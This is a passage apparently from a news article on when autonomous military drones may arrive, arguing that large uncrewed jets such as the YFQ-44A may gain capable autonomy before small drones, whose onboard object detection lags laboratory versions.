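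The timing also depends on the kind of machine. Steckler thinks capable autonomy is close for large, expensive aircraft such as Anduril's YFQ-44A, an unmanned partner for fighter jets, which can carry powerful computers and good sensors. Small drones can't carry these, and the best object-detection programs that run on their small computers perform about 30 per cent worse than the laboratory versions. He suggests this may lead to many cheap drones with human operators and far fewer large autonomous ones. If so, the first American network to direct weapons may consist of a few uncrewed jets flying alongside a human pilot, and networks of thousands of small drones like those that dominate the fighting in Ukraine may take longer.
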